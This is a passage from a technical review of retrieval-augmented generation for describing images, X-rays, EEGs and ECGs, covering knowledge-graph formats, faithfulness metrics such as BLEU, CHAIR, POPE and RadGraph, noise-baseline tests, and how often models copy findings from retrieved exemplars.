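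The evidence on triples versus sentences is mixed. Baek and colleagues compared KAPING's raw triples with sentences that a trained model wrote from them. The table shows accuracy on WebQSP with facts from Wikidata, another large graph.

| Model | No facts | Random triples | Best ten, as triples | Best ten, as sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 18.4% | 22.8% | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| OPT-6.7B | 33.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 53.0% |
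| T0-3B | 24.6% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 47.8% |
| T0-11B | 44.2% | 47.7% | 58.7% | 53.2% |

Writing the triples as sentences worked better for one model, worse for two and about the same for a fourth. Choosing the right triples made a bigger difference than the format in every row.

Researchers disagree about whether facts should be written as triples or as sentences. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) found that unordered triples worked better than fluent text for questions that depend heavily on facts. *KnowledgeNavigator* (2023) favours sentences for models not trained on structured data, and also recommends combining facts that share a subject and relation to avoid repetition. *CoTKR* (2024) may explain some of the disagreement. It found that simple rewriting loses information and does worse than raw triples, while more careful rewriting does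 better.

Rewriting a triple as a sentence can also make a false fact more believable. *OMNIA* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether triples are true, and on one dataset, presenting the triples as sentences raised accuracy by more than 5%. But one model rejected a triple that placed the pistachio tree in the plant family Theophrastaceae, then accepted it when it was written as a sentence. Pistachios belong to the cashew family. The paper also reports that models asked to rewrite a nonsensical triple tend to produce a sensible sentence unless told not to, which hides the error from any later check.

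Even a good sentence can add information that isn't in the triple. When Zhu and colleagues turn their triple about Grossmann and Einstein into a sentence, they add the true fact that Einstein used Riemannian geometry to develop general relativity. In a description, a slight change of wording can do more damage. Changing "cranes live in wetlands" to "the crane is in a wetland" turns a general fact about cranes into a claim about the photograph. A fixed template that always produces general statements seems safer than free rewriting, although none of these studies tested this on descriptions.

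Embeddings are mainly useful for large graphs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that text quickly fills the prompt, while a network can compress thousands of nodes into a single list of numbers. They judge embeddings to be much better when the graph's shape carries most of the information, as in a molecule. Text often works better for small graphs whose entities have informative names, and it works with any model because it requires no training. They also warn that the methods are hard to compare directly because researchers test them with different models, data and tasks. For a handful of facts about a picture, text is usually the practical choice, and a person can read the prompt to see where a false statement came from.

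### Building a graph from captions

General knowledge graphs contain little about what a particular kind of scene sounds or looks like, so some researchers build their own. In *M3KG-RAG*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) built one for a system that answers questions about sound and video. They started with captioned clips from three standard collections. A language model made each caption more specific using the clip's YouTube title and description, so "a dog" might become a particular breed. It then extracted triples from the new caption, and the program linked each triple to its clip.

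Next, the program simplifies names like "small brown dog" to "dog" and looks up each entity in sources such as Wikipedia and Wiktionary. If a word has several meanings, as "bank" does, the language model uses the caption to choose the right description. If the search finds nothing, the model writes a description itself. An "inspector" step then scores each description from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the intended meaning. The program retries any that score below 7 and discards those that still fail after three attempts.

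The inspector checks only the descriptions of entities, not the triples, so errors in the captions carry over into the graph. If a caption mislabels a viola as a violin, the graph will contain a triple about a violin, with an accurate description of violins attached. The YouTube text can introduce further errors. The model is instructed to keep the original caption unless the title clearly refers to the same scene, but it has to decide this from the text alone.

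Gong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Chunks and Graphs*, describe another risk of building graphs from text. The program has to decide which mentions refer to the same entity, and if it merges two different entities, it connects unrelated facts. They keep the triples as a flat list rather than joining them into a graph. They also keep the original passages, because triples leave out details.

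To answer a question about a new clip, M3KG-RAG finds up to five similar clips and collects the triples linked to them. It compares sound with sound and video with video, which avoids the modality gap. But the facts, like exemplars, then come from other recordings.

Park and colleagues therefore check the triples against the new clip. For video, an object detector looks for each triple's subject and object in four frames, and the program adds the two confidence scores. On one benchmark, the sum had to reach 1.5. A triple such as (dog, chases, ball) would pass with scores of 0.9 for the dog and 0.8 for the ball, but fail if the ball scored 0.2. For sound, a different model estimates how well the whole triple, written as a sentence, matches the audio. A language model then removes triples that don't help answer the question, and the prompt includes instructions to ignore any triple that conflicts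 with the clip.

Another language model graded the answers against reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. On VALOR, whose questions require both sound and video, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 32.4 without retrieval, 30.3 with facts from Wikidata and 44.7 with M3KG-RAG. GPT-4o improved from 46.0 to 56.5. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 36.6 when the program searched by comparing clips with the text of triples and did no checking. Comparing clips with clips instead raised this to 40.9. Adding only checking raised it to 37.0, so checking helped mostly when the search had supplied better candidates.

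The comparison with Wikidata somewhat favors the new graph, because Park and colleagues built it from the training clips of the same benchmarks, which resemble the test clips in subject and style. The video check confirms that the two things in a triple are visible, but not how they are related, so (dog, chases, ball) passes even if the dog is asleep beside the ball.

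## How is faithfulness to a signal measured?

Most studies score a generated description by comparing it with a *reference*, a description that a person wrote for the same signal. Programs can compute this score automatically, but it measures agreement with another text. A description can agree closely with the reference and still be unfaithful to the signal, which happens more easily when the prompt contains text from similar cases.

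### Overlap with a reference

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of the generated text's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of its $n$-word phrases that do. BLEU-$N$ combines these shares for all lengths up to $N$:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = B\,(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

$B$ penalizes text shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the generated text has $g$ words and the reference has $r$ words, a common version of the score is $2L/(g+r)$.

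BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words. A language model computes an embedding for each word in its context. For each word $x$ in the generated text $X$, the program finds the most similar word $y$ in the reference $Y$ and averages the similarities:

$$P=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y}\cos(x,y)$$

It does the same in the other direction to get $R$, and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. This gives credit for writing "couch" where the reference has "sofa". But "cat" and "dog" also occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar embeddings, so confusing them may lower the score only slightly.

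Suppose the reference for the earlier photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa is "a dog sleeping on a red sofa". One system copies the caption of a similar picture, while another writes its own.

| Caption | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Right animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat sleeping on a red sofa (copied) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.86 | no |
| a brown puppy naps on the couch | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | yes |

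Six of the copied caption's seven words appear in the reference, as do four of its six two-word phrases, three of its five three-word phrases and two of its four four-word phrases. The second caption is entirely faithful but shares only "a" and "on" with the reference.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example. One model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench that was not in the photograph. Another mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the invented bench got the higher CIDEr score, 0.87 against 0.54 (the CIDEr scores quoted earlier and below are multiplied by 100). Across three captioning models, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26. Training a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised its score from 107.6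 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Retrieval makes overlap scores even less trustworthy, because exemplars and references usually come from the same collection. SmallCap's exemplars are COCO captions, and so are the references for its COCO test images. They share a typical length, a style and many stock phrases, so copying an exemplar increases overlap somewhat whether or not its claims fit the new image. X-ray reports from a single hospital are probably even more alike. If the exemplar and the reference both contain the unsupported phrase "unchanged since the previous examination", copying it raises BLEU.

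A better overlap score after adding exemplars could therefore come from better content, more familiar phrasing or both. Retrieval can also matter without affecting the score. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan on question answering in which removing graph retrieval left word-overlap accuracy intact but eliminated all traceable evidence for the answers.

### Checking for invented objects

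Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR, which ignores phrasing and checks only which objects a caption mentions. It has a version for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better. The program looks for 80 kinds of object that annotators have labelled in COCO photographs, and uses a list of synonyms so that "player", for example, counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. In the example above, the copied caption mentions a cat and a sofa, but only the sofa is present, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 1/2. The puppy caption scores 0.

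CHAIR can make older scores agree better with human ratings. Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings, and combining it with CHAIR$_s$ raised this to 0.321. Both correlations are weak, but the ratings reflected general preference, not only faithfulness.

CHAIR misses wrong colours, numbers, actions and positions, as well as any object outside its 80 object categories. It also ignores omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the same models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description" of each image. When the prompt asked for "a brief description", LLaVA's average output grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of outputs with an invented object rose from 32.7%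 to 62.7%. Exemplars usually change the length of a description too, so a study that reports CHAIR should also report length.

To avoid this problem, Li, Du and colleagues devised POPE, which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has 500 images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the collection, or because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last kind is the hardest, and it resembles the errors that exemplars make more likely, since similar pictures tend to contain the same sorts of things. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, including some that belong to a different object in the same image.

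But answering questions is a different task from writing a description. A model might correctly answer that there is no cat and still write "cat" when its prompt contains three captions about cats. Some of POPE's reference answers are also unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth. Many models scored above 90% on POPE, so it no longer separates good models well.

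### Clinical scores

Researchers often evaluate a generated X-ray report by comparing its findings with those in the radiologist's report. A classifier called CheXbert labels each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an effusion, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in each report. An F1 score then measures how well the two sets of labels agree.

RadGraph F1 is more detailed. A model trained on the RadGraph annotations extracts entities and relations from both reports. If $G$ is the set from the generated report and $R$ the set from the reference, then

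$$F_1=\frac{2\,|G\cap R|}{|G|+|R|}$$

Suppose the reference says "small left pleural effusion" and the generated report says "small right pleural effusion". CheXbert assigns both the same label, so its score doesn't reflect the error. If only entities count, RadGraph F1 is $2\times3/(4+4)=0.75$, because three of the four entities match. A less important wrong word would lower the score just as much, even though a doctor who relied on the generated report might treat the wrong side of the chest.

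Either score would count the lung lesion in study 51856263 as an error, because the radiologist's report did not mention it. But both scores treat that report as a complete account of the X-ray, so a generated report would lose points for correctly mentioning a harmless old fracture that the radiologist left out.

### Checking each claim

The most direct approach is to divide a description into separate claims, check each against the signal, and report the share that the signal supports. People can do this well but slowly. For *ZINA* (2025), Wada, Matsuda and colleagues had 211 people mark the false words in 6,854 image descriptions written by 12 models. Objects accounted for 42% of the errors, attributes such as colour for 31%, numbers for 11% and relations for 9%. CHAIR would therefore miss more than half of these errors.

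Language models are cheaper judges, but they may not use the signal either. Wada and colleagues gave GPT-4o each description, the image and a detailed human-written caption, and asked it to find errors in the description. Its F1 score was 29.4 and fell only to 27.0 without the image, so GPT-4o was mostly comparing the description with the caption. Their own trained system reached 45.2. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but other studies could easily check this by also testing their judge without the signal.

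Many medical judges are not given the image. GREEN, for example, uses a language model to find and describe clinically important differences between a generated report and the reference. *RadReason* (2025) shows a judge working through a list of error types. When the reference describes the after-effects of lung surgery and no new disease, but the generated report mentions a small effusion, the judge records an additional finding. This kind of feedback is much more informative than a single number, but its accuracy still depends on the reference.

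### How far do the scores agree with experts?

Automatic scores for X-ray reports are usually tested on ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 X-rays. According to *ReEvalMed* (2025), the candidates were reports that automatic scores had retrieved as matches for the reference report. They are in effect unedited exemplars, so ReXVal is unusually relevant here. But the radiologists compared the candidates with the reference report, so even these expert counts measure faithfulness to the image only indirectly.

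*RadRef* (2026) tested whether each score ranked the report with fewer errors higher in pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray. Guessing would be right half the time. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) compared scores with radiologists' assessments of 970 other generated reports. The two studies rank the scores differently.

| Score | ReXVal pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with radiologists, 970 reports |
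|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3% | 0.37 |
| CheXbert F1 | 59.3% | −0.13 (not significant) |
| BERTScore | 57.5% | 0.47 |
| BLEU | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Other results are just as uneven. *CRIMSON* (2026) gives rank correlations with radiologists' counts of serious errors for four sets of 50 reports. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the reports in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) RadGraph's ranged from 0.41 to 0.64 and CheXbert's from 0.18 to 0.46. When *RadEval* (2025) pooled all the reports in its expert data, those with higher CheXbert scores tended to have a larger number of serious errors. RadGraph, BLEU and BERTScore showed no significant relationship with errors in the pooled data, although BLEU and BERTScore did track errors among reports on the same case. RadGraph also transfers poorly to other kinds of scan. *RadMatch* (2026) found that RadGraph's correlations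 with radiologists' judgements were at most 0.12 on reports of body CT scans.

GREEN does better, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on ReXVal in RadReason's comparison. But when a correlation pools different X-rays, a score can look accurate partly because it identifies the complicated cases. *RadRef* found that report length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of errors, and *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that reports with more findings offer more chances for error. Comparing reports on the same X-ray avoids this problem, and on that test even RadGraph gets about one pair in three wrong. A small gain on any one of these scores is poor evidence that retrieval made reports more faithful.

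### Does the model use the signal at all?

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the input and see whether the score changes. If it hardly does, the result is fairly easy to interpret.

| Test | What it means if the score hardly changes |
|---|---|
| Replace the signal with noise or a blank | The model writes much the same quality of text without the signal |
| Shuffle signals between cases | The model does not use what is specific to each case |
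| Replace the retrieved text with random text from the store | The model does not use the content of the retrieved text |
| Use the retrieved text unedited as the answer | The model adds little to what the search supplied |

SmallCap only partly passes the first test because the version with the image blanked out kept about three quarters of the full system's score.

If a system with retrieval also searches with the shuffled signal, the retrieved text changes too, and either change could lower the score. To isolate the model's own use of the signal, researchers need to keep the original retrieved text and change only the signal the model receives. Noise has another drawback. Unlike a shuffled signal, it isn't a real signal, so a model may behave strangely simply because it has never seen such input.

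Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, showed that a field can go badly wrong without such tests. Earlier researchers had trained models to use a person's EEG to reconstruct the sentence they were reading, and had reported encouraging scores. The recordings came from ZuCo, a collection of brain activity and eye movements recorded while people read sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. No sentence appeared in both the training and test data.

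Jo and colleagues trained three language models, BART, Pegasus and T5, on either EEG or random numbers. They tested each version on both kinds of input, with and without *teacher-forcing*, in which the model receives the correct previous word at every step, even if it predicted a different one. This is normal in training, but in a test it gives the model most of the correct sentence. The table shows BART's BLEU-1 scores as percentages.

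| Training input | Test input | Without teacher-forcing | With teacher-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

BART scored slightly higher with noise than with EEG throughout, and teacher-forcing almost tripled its scores. T5 was the only model to show a hint of using the EEG, scoring 16.64 with EEG and 15.54 with noise without teacher-forcing. That gap is about one point, and Jo and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance.

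One person read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. Without teacher-forcing, the model trained and tested on EEG wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The sentence is fluent but has nothing to do with the film. Reconstructing a sentence is a narrower task than describing a signal, but a captioning model could fail in the same way, by writing typical captions regardless of its input.

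*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) describes a follow-up to this criticism, in which the same researchers recommend noise baselines, tests without teacher-forcing, and reports of confidence intervals and effect sizes. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues repeated the noise test with eight models and again found no statistically distinguishable difference on ZuCo.

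Zhang, Bao and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the data, because EEG varies so much from day to day. For a new dataset, COFETT, participants read sentences and then silently recalled them, repeating the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. The researchers measured the correlation between an embedding of the EEG and an embedding of the sentence, rather than scoring generated text. The BrainBART model scored 14.9% with EEG and 6.0% with noise.

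This is better evidence that EEG carries some information about a sentence, but for all eight models, the published noise scores on COFETT are identical to two decimal places to those on ZuCo, which would be surprising if the researchers had run the noise test separately on the new data. The training and test recordings also came from different sessions with the same person, and the sentences recurred across sessions, so a model may only have had to recognise a sentence from its training data. The score also does not involve generated text, so it cannot show that a model would write a faithful sentence.

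### Comparing statements with measurements

Some signals, such as an ECG (the electrical trace of a heartbeat), allow a more direct check because software can measure them. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) tested whether retrieved diagnostic criteria had any support in the patient's own measurements.

They wrote a library of 47 cards. Fourteen could be checked against numbers, such as a QRS duration (the time the main spike of the heartbeat lasts) of at least 120 milliseconds. The other 33 concerned things like paper speed or blood potassium, for which the program had no numeric check. For each of 1,083 patients, a classifier suggested likely types of heart problem, and the program retrieved the three cards that shared most words with their names. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a structured report that listed the criteria it had applied. The researchers counted a report as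 unsupported if at least one of these criteria had no numeric check or failed it:

$$\text{unsupported rate}=\frac{\text{reports with at least one unsupported criterion}}{\text{all reports}}$$

For instance, a patient with a QRS duration of 96 milliseconds fails the first criterion above. The card is still correct as a general statement, but applying it to this patient is unfaithful.

With retrieval, the rate was 46.8%. Nearly all of these cases involved criteria that the program could not check. The researchers had deliberately filled the library with such criteria, so the figure is weak evidence of how a well-made library would perform. When they kept only the 14 checkable cards, the rate fell to 13.8%. The fairest comparison used the full library and kept the instructions and output format the same with and without the cards. In that comparison, retrieval raised the rate from 17.4% to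 31.1%.

The same check can remove unsupported criteria from a finished report. To test whether it also removed valid ones, Irankhah and colleagues used a second measurement program that was not used in the removal. Its measurements supported 269 of the criteria in the original reports, and 268 of these remained after the removal. A diagnosis can still be wrong when its criteria pass the check. Of the 204 criteria that remained in GPT-4.1-mini's reports, only 27.5% matched a finding that the cardiologists had recorded for that patient.

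Extracting the statements can also introduce errors. With one rule for recognising diagnoses in the text, 10.1% of the reports generated with retrieval were found to contain a diagnosis that the experts had not made. With a better rule, the figure for the same reports was 23.0%. The first rule had missed 846 of 1,360 diagnosis sentences.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Captioner*, tested whether a model could read an EEG at all. Their software measured 160,781 stretches of EEG to compute the answers to questions such as which hemisphere is more active, or whether a feature rises or falls over time. Their model answered 86.1% correctly, averaged so that each type of question and each possible answer counted equally. Accuracy fell to 24.7% when they gave it another recording's EEG, and to 25.3%, exactly what guessing would achieve, when they gave it a signal of zeros. So the model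 used the signal to answer the questions. They did not run this test on its captions.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored the captions by comparing each one with the measurements. In one version, the EEG encoder was trained on the questions, but the language model was trained only on captions. This version scored 82.1% for factual consistency but only 47.8% on the questions. Part of this gap may be due to the unfamiliar format, since the language model had not been trained to answer questions about EEGs. Still, the gap suggests that a model can write captions a judge finds accurate without being able to reliably report the properties they describe. Training the language model on both tasks raised the caption score slightly, to 83.5%, and the question score to 88.8%.

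Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025), in *CaTS-Bench*, apply similar checks to descriptions of time series such as air pollution readings. They call standard scores "number-blind", because a caption can overlap closely with the reference and still contain wrong values. One of their measures compares the numbers in a caption with those in a human reference. It combines the accuracy of the matched numbers, $A$, with the share of reference numbers that the caption includes, $R$, as a weighted harmonic mean:

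$$\text{numeric fidelity}=\frac{1}{0.3/A+0.7/R}$$

The larger weight on $R$ means that leaving out an important number lowers the score more than a small inaccuracy does. Another measure checks the caption against the series itself. A language model extracts any claim about the mean, spread, minimum or maximum, and a program accepts it if it is within 5% of the true value. For the series 10, 12, 20, the mean is 14, so "an average of 14.5" passes and "an average of 16" fails, even if 16 was correct for the case it was copied from. GPT-4o got 92% of its stated means right, while LLaVA v1.6 got 49%. This measure doesn't penalize captions for leaving out a statistic, so it needs to be read alongside the first one.

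Zhou and colleagues also removed the plot of the series from the prompt, leaving the series as a list of numbers. For most models the captions hardly changed, and some became more accurate, so the models had evidently been getting little from the plot. When they had to choose the plot that matched a series and its caption, all the models tested scored close to chance, while people were almost always right. Newer models may read plots better, but this weakness is a particular concern for systems like RAICL, which show the model an EEG only as a plot.

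## Do retrieved exemplars reduce errors, or do models copy them?

Retrieved exemplars can reduce a model's errors and also lead it to copy, even in the same experiment. Idoko and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for reports on their 100 test X-rays, first with the image alone and then with the reports of the three most similar patients. The exemplars doubled the CheXbert F1 score, from 0.201 to 0.402. In 55 cases, the model included a finding from the radiologist's report that it had missed without retrieval. But 76 of the 100 new reports also contained a finding that appeared in the other patients' reports and not in the radiologist's.

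Some of those matches could be coincidence, since three full reports mention a lot of findings. To estimate how many, the researchers compared the reports LLaVA had written without exemplars to the exemplars it would have received. Eighteen reports contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in those exemplars. That leaves roughly 58 reports in 100 with a false finding that probably came from the exemplars.

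The F1 score still rose because LLaVA-1.5 interprets X-rays poorly, so even a rough guess based on similar patients improved on its own interpretation. Retrieval works worst for healthy patients, because they have no disease for the model to miss and the exemplars can only add false findings.

### A search for the same findings

The encoder in that experiment mostly matched chest X-rays that look alike. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained one to find patients with the same findings. Their system, FactMM-RAG, first pairs training reports that share a diagnostic label and have a high RadGraph F1 score when compared with each other. Training then moves the embedding of each X-ray towards the embeddings of its paired cases and away from those of other cases. For a new X-ray, the system retrieves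 a single report. A version of LLaVA trained on X-rays with retrieved reports then writes the new report.

They compared this with several other search encoders, and also scored each retrieved report as if it were the final answer. The table gives CheXbert F1 scores on MIMIC-CXR for only five common findings, so these are not comparable with scores for all 14.

| Search encoder | Retrieved report, unchanged | Report written by LLaVA |
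|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 0.496 |
| GLoRIA | 0.346 | 0.476 |
| CLIP | 0.341 | 0.507 |
| MedCLIP | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Med-MARVEL (not trained on factual pairs) | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Search using the radiologist's own report | 0.992 | 0.972 |

Retrieval with the weakest encoder was slightly worse than no retrieval, while training on factual agreement produced a gain of about 0.1. Much of that gain carried over to a second hospital without further training. On 1,000 X-rays from Stanford, the score rose from 0.371 without retrieval to 0.475 with it.

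The middle column suggests where the gain comes from. When CLIP or GLoRIA chose the report, LLaVA's version was much better than the one it received, so it must have been using the X-ray. When FactMM-RAG chose the report, LLaVA's version scored no better than the report did unchanged. (On the more detailed RadGraph F1, it scored slightly better, at 0.257 against 0.249.)

The last row is an upper limit because the search picks the stored report that best agrees with the correct answer. LLaVA scored 0.972 with these reports but only 0.496 from the image alone. A model that reads X-rays at that level could hardly have checked each finding, so it probably accepted nearly everything in the report. This works well when the report is right, but it would also let wrong findings through, and LLaVA has no obvious way to tell which reports are wrong.

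### Phrases instead of whole reports

Even a well-chosen report usually covers several regions of the chest, as Zhang and colleagues note, and only some of its findings fit the new image. *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrieves short phrases, such as "small right pleural effusion".

To build the store, the researchers ran RadGraph on each training report and gave the report and RadGraph's output to the language model Llama-3.1-70B. The model listed the findings as phrases and left out comparisons with earlier scans. This produced about 243,000 different phrases. For a new X-ray, a trained network produces 50 candidate embeddings, each with a probability that it corresponds to a real finding. The program discards candidates with a probability of 0.4 or less and replaces each of the others with the nearest stored phrase. GPT-4o then turns the list into a report without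 receiving the X-ray.

RA-RRG matches every phrase to the image separately, so one patient's effusion no longer brings that patient's pacemaker with it.

On 3,858 images from MIMIC-CXR, RA-RRG reached a CheXbert micro-F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.581 for M4CXR, the best multimodal model in the comparison. Micro-F1 pools all 14 findings, so common ones dominate the score. RA-RRG also had the highest macro-F1, which averages the separate scores for each finding and so gives rare findings equal weight. It scored 0.417, and the next best model, Med-PaLM M, scored 0.398. The micro-F1 difference is too small to mean much, but RA-RRG's result is impressive because its training took 18 GPU-hours, compared with 208 for M4CXR, and its language model works from text alone.

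Park and colleagues also counted 18 words that suggest an unsupported comparison with an earlier scan. They compared RA-RRG with PromptMRG, an earlier report generator, and with a version of their system that retrieves whole sentences.

| Word | PromptMRG | Whole sentences | RA-RRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1,187 | 5,992 | 1 |
| previous | 920 | 264 | 20 |
| prior | 405 | 1,141 | 38 |
| increased | 280 | 1,125 | 869 |
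| All 18 words | 6,275 | 10,935 | 1,071 |

Retrieving sentences made the problem worse. "Unchanged" appeared in 73% of the reports generated with retrieved sentences, compared with 24% of PromptMRG's. It appeared once in RA-RRG's reports. Most of the remaining words are "increased", which is often harmless. In 278 of the 869 cases, it was part of the phrase "increased interstitial marking", which describes an abnormality visible in a single image.

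This result comes from both cleaning the store and instructing GPT-4o to avoid comparisons. Cleaning can also introduce errors. In the paper's own example, a radiologist wrote that the borders of the heart and the central chest "remain minimally changed", and Llama changed this to "cardiac and mediastinal borders unremarkable". The original sentence leaves open whether the borders are normal, but the new phrase means that they are, and any later patient whose X-ray matches it will get that claim.

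The researchers also measured entity precision, the share of RadGraph entities in the generated report that match the radiologist's report, because counting words doesn't reveal invented diseases. Precision rose from 0.311 with whole sentences to 0.334 with RA-RRG, and recall rose from 0.402 to 0.416. These gains are small and may not all come from the shorter units, because the full system also had a second image encoder, extra training techniques and GPT-4o. In a cleaner comparison, with the same encoder and no language model, sentences and phrases had almost the same micro-F1 (0.573 and 0.572), but phrases had a higher macro-F1 (0.412 against 0.377). Smaller units therefore seem to help mainly with the rarer findings.

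### Retrieval errors pass through

In RA-RRG, the retrieved phrases already form a crude report, so the language model's contribution is easy to measure. Park and colleagues joined the phrases with full stops and scored the result.

| | Retrieved phrases alone | After GPT-4o wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| Precision | 0.517 | 0.519 |
| Recall | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.257 | 0.267 |

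GPT-4o removed a few of the retrieved findings, some wrong and some right, and kept nearly all the others. In one case the search returned "pulmonary vascular congestion", which the radiologist had not mentioned, and GPT-4o included it in the report. It could not have caught this error because it had no image to check. The researchers accept this limitation because it also gives GPT-4o little opportunity to invent findings of its own.

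Some of the errors it passed on were serious. The retrieved phrases identified 62% of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases, but only 28% of the cases they flagged were in the radiologist's report. They identified just 19% of fracture cases.

Changing the language model made almost no difference. A model with 3 billion weights gave a micro-F1 of 0.582, and GPT-4o gave 0.585. Changing the image encoder mattered far more. The phrases alone scored 0.572 with an encoder trained on X-rays, but 0.470 with BiomedCLIP. Idoko and colleagues used BiomedCLIP for their searches, which may partly explain why their exemplars so often described the wrong disease.

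Showing the language model the X-ray as well evidently isn't enough to make it correct what it retrieves. FactMM-RAG does so, and its score also barely changed, from 0.605 before writing to 0.602 after.

### How much of the gain comes from the exemplars?

A system with retrieval has often had more training than the system it is compared with. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *RADAR* by training one version of their X-ray model with findings from similar patients' reports in the prompt, and another for the same extra time without them. The two performed about equally on clinical measures. Without the second version, they could easily have credited retrieval with the effect of longer training.

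The full system uses retrieval more selectively. The model drafts a report, and the program keeps only the findings that a separate image classifier also predicts. It then adds sentences from two similar patients' reports, but only about findings it has not already kept. Finally, the model lists the findings to report before it writes the text.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.565 | 0.402 |
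| Names findings first, nothing added to the prompt | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| Also receives its own confirmed findings | 0.626 | 0.447 |
| Also receives similar patients' findings | 0.627 | 0.460 |

Most of the improvement came before the prompt included any retrieved text. Adding the other patients' findings raised micro-F1 by 0.001 and macro-F1 by 0.013, so these findings, like RA-RRG's phrases, helped mainly with rarer conditions.

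In one of the paper's examples, sentences about atelectasis from other patients' reports helped the model restore a finding missing from its draft. In another, the retrieved sentences mentioned edema (fluid in the lungs), an opacity and rib fractures. The radiologist had seen an opacity but no edema, yet the final report included edema and omitted the opacity. Hou and colleagues suspect the model relied too heavily on the retrieved text, but their classifier had also wrongly predicted edema, so the exemplar may not be the only cause.

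Results are much more favourable for electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Electrocardiogram-Language Models* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open-source retrieval system for models that answer questions about an ECG in free text. The system compares a new ECG and its measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, with stored ones. It then adds the diagnostic report of the closest match to the prompt of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which receives the ECG as a sequence of tokens. The researchers trained and tested the model with and without reports, in every combination.

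| Reports in training | Reports in testing | BLEU-4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22.9 | 9.7% |
| Yes | No | 20.1 | 7.2% |
| No | Yes | 32.3 | 15.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 38.1 | 18.3% |

Retrieved reports helped even a model that had never seen them in training. A model trained with reports and then tested without them did worse than one that never had them, so it had come to depend on them. Adding more reports didn't help, with BLEU-4 at 38.1 for one report, 38.0 for five and 36.9 for ten. Moving the report between the system prompt, which holds general instructions, and the user's question also made little difference.

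Song and colleagues replaced each retrieved report with a row of dashes, which they describe as adding noise. BLEU-4 fell to 23.5 and accuracy to 8.2%, close to the scores without retrieval. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on the reports' content, not on the prompt's layout. But the dashes contain no false claims, so the test measures the effect of missing text. Testing whether this model copies errors would require reports from randomly chosen patients, which the study did not try.

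The gains also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 57.8% on questions about ECGs from the MIMIC-IV collection, but only from 37.0% to 38.3% on those from the PTB-XL collection, where two of the overlap scores fell slightly. One possible reason for the large gain is that the search may have returned the other half of the same recording, which would make the exemplar the report on the ECG being asked about. The researchers cut recordings into five-second windows and do not mention keeping a patient's other windows out of the search. Both accuracy and the overlap scores also rely on reference answers, so it's hard to tell how much more faithful the responses became.

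### Material the model was not trained on

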